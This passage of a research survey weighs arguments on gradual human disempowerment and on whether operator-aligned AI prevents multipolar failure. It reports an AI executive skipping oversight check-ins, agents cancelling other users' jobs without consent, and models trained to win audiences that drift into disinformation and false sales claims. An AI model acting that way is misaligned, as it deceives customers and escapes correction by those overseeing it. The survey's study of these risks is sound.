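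That last finding matters for AI because *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about people losing influence they already have, while the oil evidence mostly concerns people who never got it. The United States and Canada were among the eleven big oil producers of 1960, and both remained democracies. The evidence is therefore a good reason to worry about automation in autocracies, but a much weaker reason to expect elections in democracies to lose their power.

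Still, oil replaces only one kind of dependence on citizens. A government with oil money still needs human soldiers and police, whereas a highly automated state might not, so AI could have a much larger effect. The effect would probably also depend on who collects the profits. The oil curse appeared when governments took the money from foreign companies. If AI companies keep most of their profits, a government would have less to gain from ignoring its citizens, but the companies might have more power over the government.

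### Would people put up with it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence mostly with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this is unlikely. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, much as English textile workers organised to smash power looms in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

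Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They expect AI surveillance to make revolt harder, and they worry that a country that holds back will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least power. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, so his examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He also accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

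Whether resistance works probably depends a lot on timing. Strikes and mutinies are effective while employers and armies still need people. If people resist early, they could win laws that outlast their bargaining power. But if wages rise at first, as in the simplified model, many people would have little to protest about during the years when protest would be most effective. Jedlička's objection is therefore a strong one against treating disempowerment as the default, but not against treating it as a serious possibility.

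Good measurements could give people a reason to act before their wages fall. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws are becoming. They admit that it's hard to say what a well-aligned economy or culture would score. Models of the process are also at an early stage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, turned the economic part of the argument into a flowchart that runs from capable AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, but gave no probabilities. Chin notes that the process is hard to stop at the beginning because people want capable AI.

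### Lost information or lost leverage

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also suggest faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. For the longer term, they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a society of many people and AI systems. Edelman and colleagues want something similar, but the two papers share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

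Edelman and colleagues mostly blame lost information for what goes wrong, as in their social media example, while Kulveit and colleagues mostly blame lost leverage. A government might know exactly what its pensioners need and ignore them because it no longer has to care. Better models of value would do little about that. Similarly, giving users more bargaining power wouldn't help much if the platform could still only measure clicks.

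They also measure alignment differently. *Gradual Disempowerment* defines it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and its economic chapter relies heavily on what people buy. This leaves it open to the objections that Edelman and colleagues raise against preferentist models. The difficulty is greatest for culture because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, culture shapes what people want. A culture full of AI companions and engaging feeds could score well simply by changing people's tastes. They reply that one can still ask how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That seems right, but then wants alone can't be the standard, and someone has to say what welfare consists of. Thick models of value are one attempt to do this.

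To represent someone faithfully, an AI delegate has to know what that person values and why, and the interviews that Klingefjord and colleagues developed might help. But the delegate also has to offer the other side something in return, and a person whose work, taxes and military service nobody needs may have little to offer beyond a vote.

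## The view that operator alignment is enough or must come first, and the evidence

A faithful AI could help even someone with little bargaining power by warning them while their vote still counted. Several researchers think such honest warnings, given to companies and governments as well as individuals, would prevent most of the disasters Critch describes. They argued this in 2021 in replies to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Critch answered many of them there.

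### Would a faithful company let its shareholders die?

Paul Christiano argues that the companies in Critch's Production Web story are misaligned in the most ordinary sense, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't do it. He agrees that an aligned company would automate fully and produce as efficiently as it could, but says it would do so to have more to give its owners. Those owners need food and oxygen like anyone else, so if oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard on securing it as on building factories.

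This works best if the AI serves shareholders' overall interests, but companies mostly try to raise their share price. One reader pointed out that someone can own shares in a company that poisons them, so their portfolio gains while they lose overall. An AI that faithfully raised the share price would make this worse.

The argument also covers only people who own something. When Critch remarked that many employees feel used by their employers, Christiano replied that the economy serves some people better than others, which he called an important but different complaint. That's a fair reply to the Production Web, but *Full-Stack Alignment* is largely about that inequality. In the trading bot example, the bot has no obligation to serve the pension fund.

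### What it costs to look after people

A company that spends money on people might lose to rivals that reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly. He estimates that if the world as a whole saves 99% and one party saves only 95%, that party's share of the economy will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

How far the party's relative share falls depends on how saving works. If all capital doubles each period, and the economy then saves 99% and the party 95%, the economy grows by a factor of 1.98 per period and the party's wealth by 1.90. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, after about 13.5 periods, the party is about 5,700 times as rich and its relative share has fallen to 57% of what it was. If growth is instead continuous and proportional to saving, the party becomes about 6,900 times as rich and its relative share falls to 69% of what it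 was. In both cases the party is rich enough to look after many people.

The result depends heavily on the gap in saving. In the continuous version, a party that saved only 50% would end up about 105 times as rich, but with roughly 1% of its original share. Christiano expects the gap to be small because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a productive economy. He also says that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

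Critch accepts that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but worries about early competitive advantages. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them starts to favour faster, fully automated business over those values. The change is too subtle to make the two cultures' leaders negotiate, but it puts the first culture ahead, and the second copies it to keep up. Eventually neither culture can control the companies it has encouraged.

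Christiano asked where the group's advantage comes from, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy or invest in the ruthless businesses, which can then cooperate easily because they all want the same thing. Christiano didn't see why selection would favour such cooperation, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money. A concrete example would make Critch's case much stronger. But the savings calculation assumes that a party slightly behind keeps nearly all of its wealth, which might not hold in a race where the winner can shut everyone else out.

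### Honest advisers and powerful governments

Carl Shulman, who also replied to Critch, argued that a few governments could stop the Production Web and would want to. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were faithful enough not to lie about an approaching extinction, leaders would learn that they were about to die too. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective operator alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

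Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from a race between cultures to give up control, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman granted that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said the situation would be different if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

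His argument is strongest for sudden disasters that would kill the leaders too. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process, and a president who expects to stay in charge has much less reason to act on a warning that other people are losing influence.

AI advisers that are faithful to their operators can also give bad advice. Another commenter described two governments whose AI systems are bad at bargaining and so recommend, in good faith, automatic military retaliation. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be given that authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter thought that leaders might trust the system anyway, after seeing it do well at other things.

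### Could aligned AI design the cooperation?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that solving operator alignment might also solve cooperation. Even if the first aligned systems are bad at cooperating, their operators can ask them to design systems that are good at it. The systems also have a reason to become cooperative if there is even a small chance that others will too. In the earlier example of two companies that both rush out a product, each adviser could recommend the rush but also draft an agreement with inspections, under which both companies would earn 3 instead of 1.

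This seems plausible for very capable systems, but the companies need the agreement before they rush, and the AI that could write it might be the one they are rushing to build. Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between humans, while they are developing AI. Kosoy also suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start on unaligned ones. Companies or governments would have to arrange that head start without the aligned systems' help.

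Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* have debated a similar argument. One commenter claimed that the problem wouldn't threaten human existence if people had wise, faithful AI systems, because people would ask them what each form of government was likely to lead to. But he granted that aligning every AI to something like a non-profit's mission would end badly. Operator alignment therefore looks much safer when the operators are individual people than when they are institutions. One critic asked who "we" are, and what would happen after the AI said that the government needs massive reform. Another asked what good a personal AI would do if the government ran tens of thousands of stronger ones that could persuade it to agree with them.

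*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle complex problems better and even increase people's effective control. It also offers a guess that problems from gradual disempowerment are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

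Even if that guess is right, operator alignment deals with only one of the two larger dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would produce terrible outcomes if its operator had thoughtless or malicious goals. Giving such systems to several people might not help, because any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

### Is alignment a yes-or-no property?

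Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch calls the AI chief executive that skips its check-ins highly aligned because it follows the board's instructions, while Christiano calls it misaligned. Like Critch, Christiano is willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he puts this executive near the bottom of the scale.

Christiano and Critch may also be imagining different check-ins. One commenter suggested that the executive was only slightly misaligned if a small team can correct it in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training it. So Christiano can say that solving alignment would prevent the disaster, and Critch can say that highly aligned systems would still cause it, without necessarily disagreeing about what happens.

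Critch and Christiano disagree about what to work on. Critch favours research on cooperation, partly because he expects companies to deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give them an edge, and that level of reliability may be well short of what human survival requires. Christiano also doubts that commercial incentives will produce safe levels of alignment, since customers may be happy with systems that only appear to do a good job. But he concludes that more people should work on alignment early.

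Critch agrees that better alignment would help at any given date of deployment, and says he isn't asking alignment researchers to quit. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, thought fixing either failure would make the Production Web implausible. He leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought a person's own interest in one problem or the other mattered more. That seems about right, and it makes "must come first" a claim about how to prioritise a limited number of researchers, not a reason to postpone work on institutions.

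### One agent each, or one for everyone?

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a team with one AI agent per user against a single agent that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in which simulated users compete for something limited, such as computing time or clinic appointments, and ran both arrangements in each. They tested up to five leading models in each setting, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement.

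In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and a single agent 32%. Many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

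In another setting, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. In at least 94% of the runs where a team placed an order or booking, the agent that placed it was supposed to receive the request, but the request reached that agent in time in only 47–67% of those runs.

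This is mostly a test of coordination skill. An agent that never acts, or that buys dinner before reading its messages, isn't serving its own user well either. The scores measure the group's result, so they can't separate an incompetent agent from a loyal one that refuses to give way. The clearest case of agents harming other users came from the GPT and Qwen models, which stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But the runs with such interference usually had better group results. A language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

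The remedies are more informative about institutions. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results without retraining any model. In the clinic setting, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For the personal assistants, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when repeated, compared with about 46% without it. It is encouraging that fairly simple rules can fix a lot. But the researchers controlled every agent and could impose the rules, whereas competing companies would have to agree on them.

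### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train AI to win over an audience. They used two small models (versions of Qwen and Llama with about 8 billion parameters each) on tasks in sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Another AI model then looked for false or harmful content.

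Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 188.6% with the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Some of the other increases are tiny. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is about three more pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

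In one example, a trained model claims that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. Whether this is a failure of operator alignment depends on what the seller wants. A seller who wants to stay within consumer law would call the model misaligned, and Christiano could reasonably say that better training is the answer. But if the seller cares only about making the sale, the claim would be welcome, and better operator alignment might produce more lies.

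The competing pitches in training also came from the same model, so El and Zou tested the effect of rewarding audience approval, not a market in which companies respond to each other. Their experiment is decent evidence that, in small models, pressure to win can weaken an instruction to be honest. Neither experiment started with systems that anyone had shown to be aligned, so neither can settle whether aligned systems would be enough.

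### When the operator's aims are in dispute

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 raised the question of what an AI should do when its developer objects to a customer's aims. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, as The Next Web reported that month, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

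If the operator is the Pentagon, operator alignment means doing what the Pentagon asks. Anthropic wanted to limit that, and it also trains limits into Claude through its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but cannot turn it against their users' basic interests. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

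Limits like these could replace some of the protection that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts people will lose when machines take over from soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. They can also take effect faster than legislation. But a customer who dislikes one developer's limits can go to another, so a single company's refusal may achieve little unless its rivals refuse too or its product is much better. The limits also don't stop people from losing influence through thousands of ordinary, legitimate requests.

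They also give the developer power. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's limits coerce ordinary users who don't endorse them, the coercion comes from whoever set the limits, and the AI is only the means. Whether the limits are coercive depends on background conditions, which might include how easily people can use a different system.

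Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it. An elected government has a better claim to set limits on the public's behalf, but in this case the government was also the customer and wanted its supplier to set none.
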